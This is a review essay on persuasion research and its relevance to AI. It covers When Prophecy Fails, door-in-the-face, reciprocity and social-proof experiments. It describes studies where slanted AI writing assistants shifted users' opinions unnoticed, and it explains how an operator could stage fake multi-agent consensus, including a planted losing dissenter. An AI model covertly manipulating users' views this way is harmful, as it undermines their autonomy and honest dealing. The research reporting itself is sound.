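The most famous evidence for cognitive dissonance came from a flying-saucer group. Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that aliens would rescue her followers beforehand. Festinger and two other psychologists, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group under false pretences. In their 1956 book *When Prophecy Fails*, they reported that when neither the aliens nor the flood came, the group kept its beliefs and began seeking converts, although it had previously shunned publicity.

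Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with the researchers' notes, which an archive had recently unsealed, and with magazines from the time. The group had been recruiting for months. One follower, the physician Charles Laughead, published letters about the prophecy in a magazine that autumn and announced a book of Martin's teachings. According to the notes, Martin said that her job until the cataclysm was to gather followers. After the prophecy failed, Martin recanted and the group soon broke up.

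The researchers also influenced the events they were observing. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority called "Brother Henry", and he encouraged them. On the night the aliens failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain why, walked out, and told Laughead that he was losing his own faith. Laughead replied that he had given up too much to doubt, which Riecken took as confirmation of the theory. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote only after this that God had called off the flood because of the group's goodness, a message the book presents as the believers' way of rescuing their faith.

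Kelly adds that later studies of failed prophecies, among Pentecostals, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses, mostly found that recruitment or commitment stayed flat or fell. A single group with many undercover psychologists in it was never strong evidence, and the essay experiments don't depend on it. But the case has persuaded generations of readers that contradicting a belief tends to strengthen it, and nothing in the archive supports that conclusion.

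### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

For anyone studying AI, the result that held up is more useful than the one that failed, because it doesn't require a persuader to carefully manage people's feeling of free choice. If producing arguments is enough, almost anything that gets people to produce them might work. A chatbot could ask someone to rehearse the other side's case before a debate. A writing assistant could suggest the next few words of an argument whenever the writer pauses, without having to ask for anything.

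*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large experiment on whether people come to hold a view that an AI helps them argue for. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences, in a mock Reddit discussion, on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. They could accept a suggestion word by word or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the model argue to some writers that social media is good for society and to others that it is bad.

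The posts shifted towards the model's side by about half a standard deviation. Laziness doesn't seem to fully explain the shift, even though people paid by the task may accept whatever finishes it. Writers composed 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the model. Those who spent four to six minutes on the post, plenty of time for five sentences, still wrote posts that leaned towards the model's side (d = 0.34).

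Opinions in a later survey shifted less. Among people who wrote unaided, 35% said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant favoured it (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved people the other way by a similar amount (d = 0.19). The cleanest comparison is between the two assisted groups, which differed only in the view the assistant favoured. Adding the two shifts together puts these groups about 0.4 standard deviations apart.

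Few participants noticed the model's bias or its influence on them. Only 10% of those the model agreed with said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those it disagreed with. Only about a fifth of those who disagreed with the model thought it had influenced their argument. Most participants failed to guess the purpose of the study, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

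Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask participants for their opinions beforehand, because they feared people would then stick to them. They asked at the end what participants had thought before they started, but the assistant had influenced those answers too. The comparison between groups is still sound because participants were randomly assigned, but the study can't reliably show whether the assistant changed opponents' minds or mainly encouraged people who already leaned its way.

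Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues (2026) extended the work to more divisive questions. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes their two experiments, in which more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on issues including standardised tests in education, the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Some wrote with a biased autocomplete and others without help. The opinions of those who used it again moved towards the model's position, on every political topic and among people of all political leanings, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

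The researchers also tried warning people that the assistant was biased, either before or after they wrote, but neither warning prevented the shift. This is worse than the low awareness in the 2023 study, because it suggests that people would be influenced even if they knew about the bias. A general warning may be too vague to help, though, since someone who knows that an assistant is biased still has to decide whether a particular sentence about exam scores is a fair point, and it may well be.

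### Writing the argument or just reading it

Self-persuasion could explain these shifts, but a simpler explanation is that people change their minds when they read arguments, and a slanted assistant gives the writer a stream of arguments for one side. The fee experiment can't separate the two explanations either, because students who wrote the neutral essay had no reason to think about the case for higher fees, and no group read someone else's argument for higher fees without writing.

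Jakesch and colleagues doubted that information alone explained the model's influence, because the model affected the first sentence of people's posts as strongly as the last, whereas the effect of good arguments should build gradually. This is weak evidence, because it concerns what people wrote rather than what they believed afterwards, and the first suggestion could contain the most persuasive point. They also noted that the model had more influence on people who accepted many suggestions. That would follow if writing an argument changes minds, but people who already agreed with the model also accepted more of its suggestions.

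They also considered a social explanation, that people go along with the assistant as they might with a human co-writer, which would fit the "computers are social actors" account. But the assistant had no name or personality, and nothing in people's comments suggested that they felt obliged to it.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues provided better evidence by giving some people ready-made arguments to read. The biased suggestions changed opinions more than these arguments did, so exposure to the content can't explain the entire effect. The researchers attribute the difference to people having, in effect, written the biased views themselves.

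That explanation is plausible, but the two groups differ in more than whether they write. A writer waiting for the next sentence has to look at each suggestion and decide whether to use it, often before forming a view, while a reader can skim a list of arguments. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Reactive Writers*. They gave 19 people a slanted assistant, then played each person's session back to them and asked what they had been thinking at each point. They also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions.

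Reading and judging suggestions became a central part of the work and took some of the time people would otherwise have spent thinking of their own ideas. Suggestions often arrived before writers had worked out what they wanted to say. Writers developed suggested ideas in their own words and felt fully in control because they could always change the text. In the logs, essays were more likely to cover a topic if the assistant had raised it, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. This may be partly because a model that continues people's sentences tends to suggest topics they were already approaching.

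If Bhat and colleagues are right, exposure and writing are two stages of one process, in which the assistant provides the idea and the writer then argues for it. Counting accepted words would underestimate the assistant's influence, because a writer who rejects a sentence about cyberbullying may then write a better one making the same point. The process would also differ from the fee experiment, where students had to find the arguments themselves. Self-persuasion may be weaker when the assistant supplies the starting point, or stronger because it is better than anything the writer would have thought of.

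The replay tool that Bhat and colleagues built could help separate the stages. One group would write with a slanted assistant. Each person in a second group would watch a recording of one of those sessions and judge every suggestion as it appeared, but write nothing. Both groups would give the same suggestions similar attention, so any extra change of opinion in the first group would come from the writing. Detecting an extra shift of 0.1 standard deviations, half the effect in the 2023 experiment, would take about 1,600 people in each group.

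To test whether the effect transfers from human persuaders to AI, researchers would also need human co-writers who offered the same slanted suggestions. Without them, we can only compare very different studies. The fee essay moved opinions by 0.26 to 0.31 standard deviations and the GPT-3 assistant by about 0.2, a similar order of magnitude, even though the assistant's users were free to argue for any view.

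The answer would also help predict how much newer tools influence their users. Many people now ask a chatbot for a complete draft instead of accepting suggestions a few words at a time. If writing the argument is what changes people's views, a finished essay should influence users less than autocomplete does, because they wrote none of the argument. If exposure is enough, the essay could influence them just as much, provided they read it.

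## Asking for too much first: door-in-the-face and reciprocity

Door-in-the-face reverses the order of foot-in-the-door. The requester first asks for something large enough to be refused, then makes the smaller target request. The usual explanation is reciprocity. The requester has made a concession, so the other person feels they should make one too. A chatbot loses nothing when it settles for less, so its concession may put no pressure on people.

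### The trip to the zoo

Robert Cialdini and colleagues published three experiments on the technique in 1975. In the first, student assistants stopped people walking alone on the Arizona State University campus and asked them to take a group of young delinquents to the zoo for two hours. When this was the only request, 16.7% agreed. The assistants first asked others to spend two hours a week for at least two years as a kind of big brother or sister to someone at a juvenile detention centre. All of them refused, and 50.0% then agreed to the zoo trip.

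With an average compliance rate of one third, that gap gives an r of about .35:

(0.500 − 0.167) / (2√(1/3 × 2/3)) ≈ .35

These figures, which textbooks often cite, come from the most favourable of the three experiments. Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues (2023) collected the rates from all three in *Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years* to compare with their own study of a robot.

| Experiment (1975) | Large request refused first | Bare request | Difference | r |
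|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50.0% | 16.7% | +33 pp | .35 |
| Second | 45.5% | 31.6% | +14 pp | .14 |
| Third | 54.2% | 33.3% | +21 pp | .21 |

Compliance after the large request hardly varied between experiments. The first experiment had the biggest gap because unusually few people agreed to the smaller request on its own, which could easily be chance with around 24 people per group.

Each experiment also included a control group to test whether the requester's retreat mattered. In the first, the assistant described both favours together and let people choose. They agreed no more often than people who heard only about the zoo, so knowing about the larger favour was not enough. In the second, one person made the large request and a different person made the small one, and compliance fell to 10.5%. In the third, the assistant began with another favour about as small as the zoo trip, and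 compliance was 33.3%, the same as for the small request alone. So asking twice helps only if the second request is smaller than the first and the same person makes both.

If the second control's result is right, a company should gain nothing by having a chatbot make the outrageous request and then a human make the reasonable one, and it may lose some goodwill.

### The replication in Cologne

Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century*, repeated the third experiment at the University of Cologne, using the same requests with 410 people, nearly six times as many as in the original. Assistants approached only people of their own sex who were walking alone, and did not recruit in the ten minutes before classes began.

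After refusing the two-year commitment, 51.3% of people agreed to the zoo trip, compared with 37.9% of those who heard only the target request and 29.6% of those who first heard another request of similar size. These rates come from passages of the paper that readers copied to the annotation service Hypothesis (2021). The gain over the target request alone is 13 percentage points, or an r of about .13. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 26 points, so the technique very probably worked, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

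Genschow and colleagues, like Cialdini's team, left out people who accepted the large request. Unlike the exclusions in the bank chatbot experiment, this removed the most helpful people, who would presumably have gone to the zoo too. The true effect may therefore be slightly larger than the published one.

All of the participants were students, most were women, and the data exclude anyone who walked past without stopping. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Genschow conceded that this was "just one replication of one experimental finding". FORRT's replication atlas lists no other replication in its entry for the 1975 paper, *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*. Even so, door-in-the-face has a better replication record than foot-in-the-door.

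### Saying yes and turning up

The zoo experiments counted people who said they would go. The *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) pooled 89 comparisons that also measured whether people said yes and found an average r of .14, almost exactly the Cologne result. In 53 comparisons that checked whether people did what was asked, the average r was only .08.

If a third of people comply overall, an r of .08 is a gain of about 8 percentage points. The gain in the first zoo experiment was 33 points (r = .35). That effect was two and a half times the pooled effect on agreeing to a request and more than four times the pooled effect on carrying it out.

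Until recently, it was unclear whether the technique affects behaviour at all. An earlier meta-analysis, *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (Feeley, Anker and Aloe, 2012), found that it increased verbal compliance but had no statistically significant effect on behaviour (r = .052). The newer review includes more comparisons, and in it the effect on behaviour grew over the decades while the effect on verbal compliance stayed the same.

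One reason for the gap may be that people say yes to escape an awkward moment and then don't follow through. The results for different kinds of request fit this explanation. In the 2012 analysis, the technique was better at getting people to promise to volunteer than to promise money, but in the 2025 review, it was better at producing actual donations than actual volunteering. Someone who agrees to donate can often pay immediately, whereas a volunteer has days to change their mind. A chatbot that can take a payment or a signature in the same window would leave people little time to back out.

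*Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, an early meta-analysis that found an average r of .15, concluded that door-in-the-face works only when the second request follows quickly and the request serves a good cause. A chatbot can easily meet the first condition. The second is a problem for a sales chatbot that opens with an absurdly high price, because nearly all the favourable evidence concerns charities and volunteering.

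The technique can also reduce compliance. University of Texas at Austin's *Popular Door-in-the-Face Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013) describes three experiments with 710 people, about half of whom heard an extreme charitable request before a small one, such as giving $10. After refusing the extreme request, people who tended to think abstractly were less likely to grant the small one than people who thought concretely. When the researchers made only the small request, a high percentage of both groups agreed. Self-perception might explain this, as abstract thinkers may be readier to conclude from one refusal that they aren't the sort of person who gives to the cause.

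### What a retreat does to people

Cialdini and colleagues explained the effect with the rule "You should make concessions to those who make concessions to you". A person who has just refused can concede only by agreeing to the smaller request. There are at least three other explanations.

One explanation for door-in-the-face is contrast. Two hours at a zoo sounds like very little to someone who has just imagined two years of weekly visits. Another is guilt, which an overview by EBSCO, a research database company, mentions alongside reciprocity. People feel bad about refusing, and the smaller request lets them make up for it.

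The last explanation is social responsibility. On this view, people see someone who needs help, believe that decent people help, and find it hard to refuse that person twice. *The psychological reality of the door-in-the-face it's helping, not bargaining* reports two studies of how people see the exchange, whose results support this view. Feeley and colleagues also favoured this explanation in 2012, because the technique worked best when the request was for a good cause, which would matter little if the exchange were a negotiation.

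The explanations make different predictions about a machine.

| Explanation | Why people grant the smaller request | Prediction when a machine asks |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal concession | The requester gave something up, so they should too | Fails, unless people see a sacrifice by the machine or its owner |
| Contrast | The request looks small beside the first one | Works as well as for a human |
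| Guilt | They want to make up for refusing | Weakens, if refusing a machine causes little guilt |
| Social responsibility | Someone needs their help | Works when people in need will benefit, fails when only the machine does |

Genschow and colleagues found that people did not comply more when the first request was as small as the second. They took this as support for reciprocity, since the requester had conceded nothing. But contrast predicts the same result, because a first request of the same size doesn't make the second look smaller. Guilt fits the result less well, because people should, if anything, feel guiltier about refusing to give two hours than about refusing to give two years, for which anybody has a good excuse.

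Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976), in *Perceptual contrast versus reciprocal concession as mediators of induced compliance*, tried to separate the first two explanations. When requesters retreat, they usually settle for less and make the favour easier for the other person at the same time. Miller and colleagues phoned second-year students about unpaid work in a mental health programme and arranged for these two changes to happen separately.

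The caller asked some students for two years of weekly work and then for a single two-hour session, which is the usual sequence. He made two requests to others, each for a single session. In one version he said the second job was just as important to him but easier for the student. In the other he said it was just as important to the programme but "not as advantageous to me to fill", so he was giving something up but the student's task was no easier. A control group heard only the target request. Students who agreed had to make an appointment with the programme's coordinator, and the researchers recorded who came.

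| Second request | Agreed | Kept the appointment | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far less work than the first | 76.5% | 64.7% | 17 |
| Same hours, easier for the student | 78.9% | 57.9% | 19 |
| Same hours, less useful to the caller | 40.0% | 25.0% | 20 |
| No earlier request | 28.6% | 14.3% | 21 |

Making the job easier for the student worked as well as the full technique. The caller's sacrifice had no significant effect on its own. If door-in-the-face works by making the job easier for the person being asked, a chatbot can use it without having anything to give up.

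The experiment doesn't quite establish this. Unlike the control group, some students were told that the second job was easier, and that might have persuaded them even without an earlier request. The sacrifice condition had the opposite problem, since "this doesn't help me as much" is a poor reason to do someone a favour. The percentages are also very rough, because each group had only about 20 students. As in the other studies, the researchers dropped the students who had accepted the first request, and here there were ten.

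Cialdini's controls count against a simple version of the contrast explanation. People who heard about both favours at once could compare them, but were no more willing to go to the zoo. The smaller favour should also look just as small when a different person asks for it, but the second requester didn't get more help. Miller and colleagues replied that people may need to consider and refuse the large request before they use it as a standard for comparison, and that they have no reason to compare requests from unconnected people. That could be true, but it makes contrast harder to distinguish from rival explanations.

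Researchers have not settled which explanation is correct. The most useful experiment with a chatbot would vary who benefits from the request. The chatbot could ask some people to help a food bank and others to help improve the chatbot, in both cases starting with a large request and making a smaller one after people refuse. The social responsibility explanation predicts that the technique will work only for the food bank, while the contrast explanation predicts that it will work for both.

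### Returning a favour to a computer

Reciprocity can also begin with a gift or some help instead of a concession. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) tested whether people would repay a computer, as the "computers are social actors" account predicts. They randomly assigned 76 people to four groups.

1. Each person used a computer to search the web for information they needed. For half of them it returned very useful results, and for the others mediocre ones.
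2. Each person then had the chance to help a computer build a colour palette suited to human eyes, by comparing colours on the screen. They could do as many comparisons as they liked.
3. Half did this on the computer that had run their search, and half on an identical computer.

Among people who had received good results, those who stayed at the same computer did far more for it.

| After very useful search results | Same computer | Different computer |
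|---|---|---|
| Colour comparisons completed | 11.0 | 5.9 |
| Seconds spent | 104.4 | 60.3 |
| Correct answers | 4.47 | 3.19 |

In the groups with mediocre results, people who stayed at the same computer made more mistakes than people who moved to another one, which Fogg and Nass describe as retaliation. This rules out the explanation that people simply work harder on a machine they are used to.

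The people who moved to a different computer are close to a control group that received only the request, but each group had only 19 people. The published test statistics also look wrong. Taken literally, the statistic for the number of comparisons implies an effect size (d) of nearly 5, which would mean the two groups hardly overlapped. The averages are a safer guide, and they still show a startling effect, with people doing nearly twice as much work in return for a web search.

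The effect may not be as large today, because the experiment relied on moving people to an identical machine, as did the Stanford study of politeness to computers, which Heyselaar failed to replicate. People may also help a computer that has produced good results because they expect it to put their work to good use, rather than to repay it, and they may not bother with one that has just performed badly. That would produce both the "reciprocity" and the "retaliation" without anyone feeling indebted.

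Research on reciprocity with robots has had mixed results. Büttner and colleagues describe two experiments by Sandoval and colleagues. In one, people played bargaining and cooperation games with a robot and with a human. They preferred to cooperate with the human, but how much they reciprocated did not differ significantly between the two. In the other, a robot asked for a small favour during a game of rock-paper-scissors and offered some people money for it. When the robot later asked for help with another task, the people it had offered money helped less. Some may have thought the robot was malfunctioning. Payment also weakened the foot-in-the-door effect, as self-perception theory predicts.

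### A robot in the pedestrian zone

Büttner and colleagues ran what was, to their knowledge, the first door-in-the-face experiment with a robot. They set up a stand in a pedestrian zone in Goslar, Germany, with a poster inviting people to talk to a humanoid robot called Jaime. Two researchers told passers-by that they were from the university and wanted to test a voice interaction, then led volunteers to the robot. The researchers stepped back to make the conversation private and noted the answers from a distance.

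Jaime ran a fixed script and could recognise little more than "yes" and "no". It said it was recruiting volunteers to explain German culture to international students, for example by cooking together or exploring the Harz mountains. It asked 53 people to do this for two hours a week for two years, then asked anyone who said no to help just once, for two hours. It asked another 49 people only for the single two-hour session.

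| | Large request first | Smaller request only |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to two years | 13 (24.5%) | not asked |
| Agreed to two hours | 9 (17.0%) | 25 (51.0%) |
| Refused everything | 31 (58.5%) | 24 (49.0%) |

Nearly a quarter of people agreed to a two-year commitment, compared with 0 to 8% in the 1975 experiments. Earlier researchers dropped such people from the analysis, but doing that here makes the comparison unfair, because the 13 who agreed were probably the keenest people in the group and the control group still contains people like them. Without those 13, only 9 of the remaining 40 (22.5%) agreed to help once, compared with 51.0% of people who were asked only that, which makes the robot's large first request seem to have halved compliance.

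Büttner and colleagues therefore prefer to count everyone who agreed to either request. By that count, 41.5% of the door-in-the-face group agreed, against 51.0% of the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 29 percentage points to a gain of about 10. The 13-point gain usually found with human persuaders lies just outside that interval, so the result is some evidence against the technique. However, a study of this size had only about a one in four chance of detecting such a gain.

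The failure can't be attributed to the robot, because the experiment had several other problems. The large request was too attractive to provoke refusals. Cooking with foreign students appeals to people more than mentoring young offenders does, and some of the passers-by were graduates of the university. Jaime also asked people only whether they could imagine helping "in principle". Several said afterwards that they had answered at random to test the speech recognition, and they felt no obligation to keep a promise to a robot.

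People who don't expect a machine to hold them to an answer have no need to refuse it, and door-in-the-face can't begin without a refusal. But the experiment had no human requester, so nobody knows whether people in Goslar would have taken one any more seriously. Büttner and colleagues planned to repeat the experiment on a campus, with the original wording, a robot that approaches people by itself and a human requester for comparison.

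Another robot study used a more convincing request. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), researchers told participants that the experiment was over. While the participants waited for their credits, a robot rolled in with a tablet inviting them to fill in a 300-question survey. The researchers measured how many questions the participants agreed to answer. The study compared a tall robot with a short one and used only a single request, so it did not test door-in-the-face. The 300-question survey would work well as the opening request in such a test, followed by a request to answer 20 questions.

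### Offers from a language model

No adequately sized experiment appears to have tested whether people comply more when a chatbot built on a large language model uses door-in-the-face or does them a favour before making a request. The closest recent evidence comes from games about dividing money, which show how people judge an unreasonable demand from an AI.

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,658 people rated how socially appropriate actions were when a human took them, or when a language model took them on a human's behalf. The first experiment used the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. People rated eight of the eleven possible splits less appropriate when the model made them, including every split that gave the larger share to the model's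 own side.

The second used the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing. The paper cites a 2025 experiment in which people rejected low offers from an AI more often than low offers from a human, and high offers less often. In the ratings, however, people considered it no more acceptable to reject a low offer from an AI than from a human, and more acceptable to reject a generous one. Evidently, we can't infer how people will treat an AI in a negotiation from what they consider proper.

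An AI that opens with an outrageous demand may therefore cause more offence than a human would, making people less willing to agree to the second request. But if people accept good offers more readily from an AI, the smaller request might make up for that. The ratings and the cited result concern single offers, so they don't settle the question for door-in-the-face, which depends on moving from one offer to another.

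These games point to a case where a machine's concession would be real. When a language model negotiates rent for a landlord and lowers its demand by £100 a month, the landlord gives up that money. A tenant who knows this has a person to repay with a concession. When a chatbot asks users to rate its answers, there is no such person to repay, or only a company that would like more data. If reciprocal concession is the right explanation, door-in-the-face should work much better for the landlord's chatbot than for the one asking for ratings.

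An experiment would need about 200 people in each of two groups to detect the pooled r of .14, and about 600 in each to detect the r of .08 for what people actually do. The researchers would also have to test beforehand that people refuse the large request when a chatbot makes it. People might agree because typing "yes" to a machine has no consequences, as the people testing Jaime's hearing had noticed.

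## Following the crowd and following authority

Social proof relies on other people having already agreed to a request, and authority relies on someone with expertise or rank saying you should agree. Both involve a third party, whereas the techniques so far rely on what the target has already said or done, or on something the requester gives up. The classic experiments on social proof and authority have replicated fairly well with human requesters. AI could change social proof more than any other technique, because whoever runs a chatbot can also supply the crowd that agrees with it.

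### Asch's lines

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch seated one real participant among six to eight actors and asked each person in turn to say aloud which of three lines matched a reference line. The task was easy, but in some rounds all the actors gave the same wrong answer. Franzen and Mader (2023) report in *The power of social influence* that Asch's 123 participants went along with the error in 36.8% of those rounds. They repeated the experiment with 210 people recruited on the University of Bern campus.

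The conformity effect has survived. The Swiss participants, each seated among five actors, gave the wrong answer in 33% of the rounds in which the actors did, and almost never when the actors were right. Franzen and Mader promised about half of the participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and that group gave the actors' wrong answer in 25% of those rounds. An older meta-analysis of 44 close replications also found an average conformity rate of 25%.

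The actors then answered five yes-or-no questions about politics. 72% of participants said that trade unions should have more power when all the actors said so, compared with 29% when all the actors said the opposite. Across the five questions, the actors' answers shifted participants' answers by an average of 38 percentage points.

Participants spoke in front of the group, so these figures show compliance more than persuasion. Psychologists distinguish informational influence, where people take the others' answer as evidence, from normative influence, where they go along to avoid standing out. A franc gives people no reason to change their answer if they believe the group, so the drop from 33% to 25% suggests that some people knew the right answer but gave the wrong one.

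Conformity also depends on who is in the crowd. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a Bosnian replication in which people conformed more to a majority from their own group than to one from another group. AI agents might have less influence if people don't see them as peers.

### The hotel towels

Asch's participants could hear the majority, but in most everyday uses of social proof, people only read about it. Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius (2008) tested the written form with cards asking hotel guests to reuse their towels. Of the guests who got a standard card about protecting the environment, 35.1% reused their towels, compared with 44.1% of those whose card said that most guests do so.

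In a second experiment, compliance was 37.2% with the standard card, 44.0% with a card about other guests in general, and 49.3% with a card about guests who had stayed in the same room. The last result is odd, because a room's previous occupants have nothing special in common with the next guest.

A gain of 9 percentage points at these rates corresponds to an r of about .09, and it was only just significant in the first experiment. Bohner and Schlüter (2014) tried similar cards in two German hotels. Both kinds of card increased reuse compared with no card, but the cards about other guests did no better than the standard appeal. Guests at these hotels already reused their towels at a high rate, which left less room for improvement. Scheibehenne, Jamil and Wagenmakers (2016) pooled seven towel experiments and found that the combined evidence favoured the social message, though most of the studies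 were inconclusive on their own. The social message probably has a real but small effect.

In these experiments, the request came on a card rather than from a person. A chatbot that truthfully reports what other customers do is much like the card, so there is little reason to expect this form of social proof to fail when a chatbot uses it.

### An AI that gets persuaded first

Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, added a second AI agent to the chat as another target of persuasion. They recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, 120 for each of four conditions. In all four, an agent running on GPT-4.1 spent five turns urging the participant to eat more regular or better balanced meals.

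In three conditions, an agent called Yuu also took part and raised doubts from the start. It began to agree in the third turn in two of these conditions, and stayed doubtful throughout in the other. Some participants first had a five-turn casual chat with Yuu about exercise, sleep or cleaning. Attitude change was the difference, on a five-point scale, between how people said beforehand that they ate and how they said afterwards that they would like to eat. The last column compares each condition with the control, and is calculated from the published differences between the groups.

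| Second agent | Casual chat first | Attitude change compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | No | 0 |
| Persuaded in the third turn | Yes | +0.27 |
| Persuaded in the third turn | No | −0.16 |
| Never persuaded | Yes | −0.36 |

Only the last row differs significantly from the control. An unpersuaded companion made people less willing to change, but a persuaded one did not clearly make them more willing than having no companion did. The two conditions with a casual chat differ only in whether Yuu was persuaded, so they give the cleanest comparison, and the gap between them was 0.63 points.

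Participants also reviewed the conversation and rated how far they had accepted the argument at each turn. Their acceptance jumped in the third turn, when Yuu gave in, which Sasaki and Inaba take as a sign of conformity. But in the first two turns, while Yuu was still sceptical, these participants had been less accepting than the control group, so much of the jump may be recovery from doubts Yuu had encouraged. The researchers had also made everyone practise judging whether an agent had been persuaded, so these participants were probably watching for Yuu to give in more closely than an ordinary user would.

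Adding a fake fellow customer helped the persuader little on average, and a sceptical one made persuasion less effective. The experiment had no human in Yuu's place, so it doesn't show whether a person would have had more influence.

### Several agents with one opinion

Asch found his conformity effect with a unanimous group. Attempts to reproduce it with robots have had mixed results. Sasaki and Inaba describe one study in which people did not conform significantly to a group of robots, another in which they did, and a third in which children conformed but adults tended to resist.

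Three recent experiments used groups of software agents. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) told 93 people that they would discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. All participants read the same arguments in the same order, presented either by a single agent or by several taking turns, so any difference between the groups should come from the number of agents.

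On a six-point scale, participants moved 0.51 points towards the view of three agents who disagreed with them, but 0.16 points away from the view of a single agent who did. Five disagreeing agents did not draw participants towards their view significantly more than one did. When the agents agreed with participants, five agents made participants' views more extreme than three did, but not significantly more extreme than one did. With about 31 people per group and several comparisons, this uneven pattern could easily be due to chance.

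Reports of pressure rose more steadily with the number of agents. Only one person (3%) who met a single agent felt pressured to agree, compared with 12% of those who met three and 20% of those who met five. One participant compared the five to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". A host agent added to the pressure on some people by pointing out that all the others agreed. People did not report taking the arguments as better evidence when more agents made them, so the influence they noticed was normative.

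In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people in Britain and the United States discuss one factual claim and one question of values with three GPT-4o agents. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one opposed the participant and two supported them. In the last, the two supporters changed sides one after the other.

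The united agents produced the fastest and largest changes of opinion on the factual claim, but the differences were smaller and less consistent on the question of values. This measure of opinion change counts movement in either direction, so it includes people who moved further toward their original view. When Lee and Lee took direction into account, the gap between the united agents and those that changed sides fell just short of significance (p = .052). People facing three opponents presumably also read more arguments against their view, a problem that Song and colleagues had avoided.

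In the largest of the three studies, *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people saw profiles of real individuals and predicted whether each person earned over $50,000, would reoffend or would want a second date. Participants made 50 predictions, and before finalising each one they read advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was right 70% of the time. The table shows how often people who disagreed with the advice switched to the AI majority's answer.

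| Advice | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single AI | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Five AIs, all agreeing | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Five AIs, four agreeing | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five AIs, three agreeing | 30% | 21% | 28% |

One dissenting adviser cut switching by 29 points for reoffending and 23 points for dating. The drop for income was smaller and not significant. Adding advisers made little difference overall because larger panels split more often.

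Tsuchiya and Baba didn't assign agreement at random. The AIs probably agreed on the clearer cases, where people may have been readier to doubt their first answer anyway, so the table overstates the effect of agreement by an unknown amount. But people also followed unanimous panels that were wrong. Participants who started with the right answer kept it only 21% to 42% of the time, depending on the task, when all three AIs gave the wrong answer, and 60% to 75% of the time when two of the three did.

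Tsuchiya and Baba argue that people treat agreement among AIs as evidence when a question has a right answer, which would explain why Song and colleagues saw no such effect on social issues. The weaker results on values in Lee and Lee's experiment also fit this explanation. If it is right, a crowd of agents should be better at persuading people of a false factual claim than of an unwelcome opinion.

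### How one operator can manufacture agreement

Agreement between advisers adds evidence only if they could have disagreed. Suppose three advisers each get 70% of yes-or-no questions right and make their mistakes independently. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and all three are wrong 2.7% of the time (0.3³), so when they agree, they are right in 34.3 out of 37 cases, or 93%. Three copies of one model that always give the same answer are still right only 70% of the time. Someone who mistakes the copies for independent advisers will be 93% confident in an answer that has a 70% chance of being right.

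A lone human persuader can claim that everyone agrees, but needs other people to stage a majority. To test 210 participants, Franzen and Mader used three teams of seven student assistants, with five actors in every session. A chatbot operator can produce five or five hundred agreeing voices by running the same program under different names. The operator can also decide when each voice speaks and which ones seem to change their minds. In Lee and Lee's experiment, people became more confident as the agents gradually converged, and ended up more confident than those who had faced a single steady dissenter. Lee and Lee call a staged majority "consensus theater" and warn that agents can repeat one another's false claim until it seems well supported.

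Knowing that they are dealing with AI does not make people immune to its influence. Participants in Song and colleagues' study knew they were talking to AI and still felt pressure. Tsuchiya and Baba gave some AI panels human faces, names and a conversational tone, and people switched about as often as they did for plainly presented AIs. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), 51% of people in networks containing a bot said afterwards that they had met one, yet participants still moved towards the bot's beliefs. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because 22% of people in networks without a bot also thought they had met one, and the bot was giving accurate information.

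People seem to discount agreement when it looks arranged. Some of Lee and Lee's participants found the agents repetitive or scripted, concluded that they were working together, and held to their own view more firmly. Others dismissed the agents that agreed with them as "yes-men" and gave more weight to the lone critic. An operator could exploit this by adding a dissenting agent that loses the argument.

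None of these experiments kept the crowd's messages the same while varying who people believed had sent them. Researchers could show everyone the same three messages and describe the senders to some as three people, to others as three AI systems from different companies, and to others as three copies of one system. If people reason well, the copies should have no more influence than a single message. The studies also measured opinions and predictions, so they don't show whether a crowd of agents makes people more likely to grant a request, but Tsuchiya and Baba cite research in which several language-model characters that shared participants' identity encouraged generous acts such as donating.

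### Milgram's shocks

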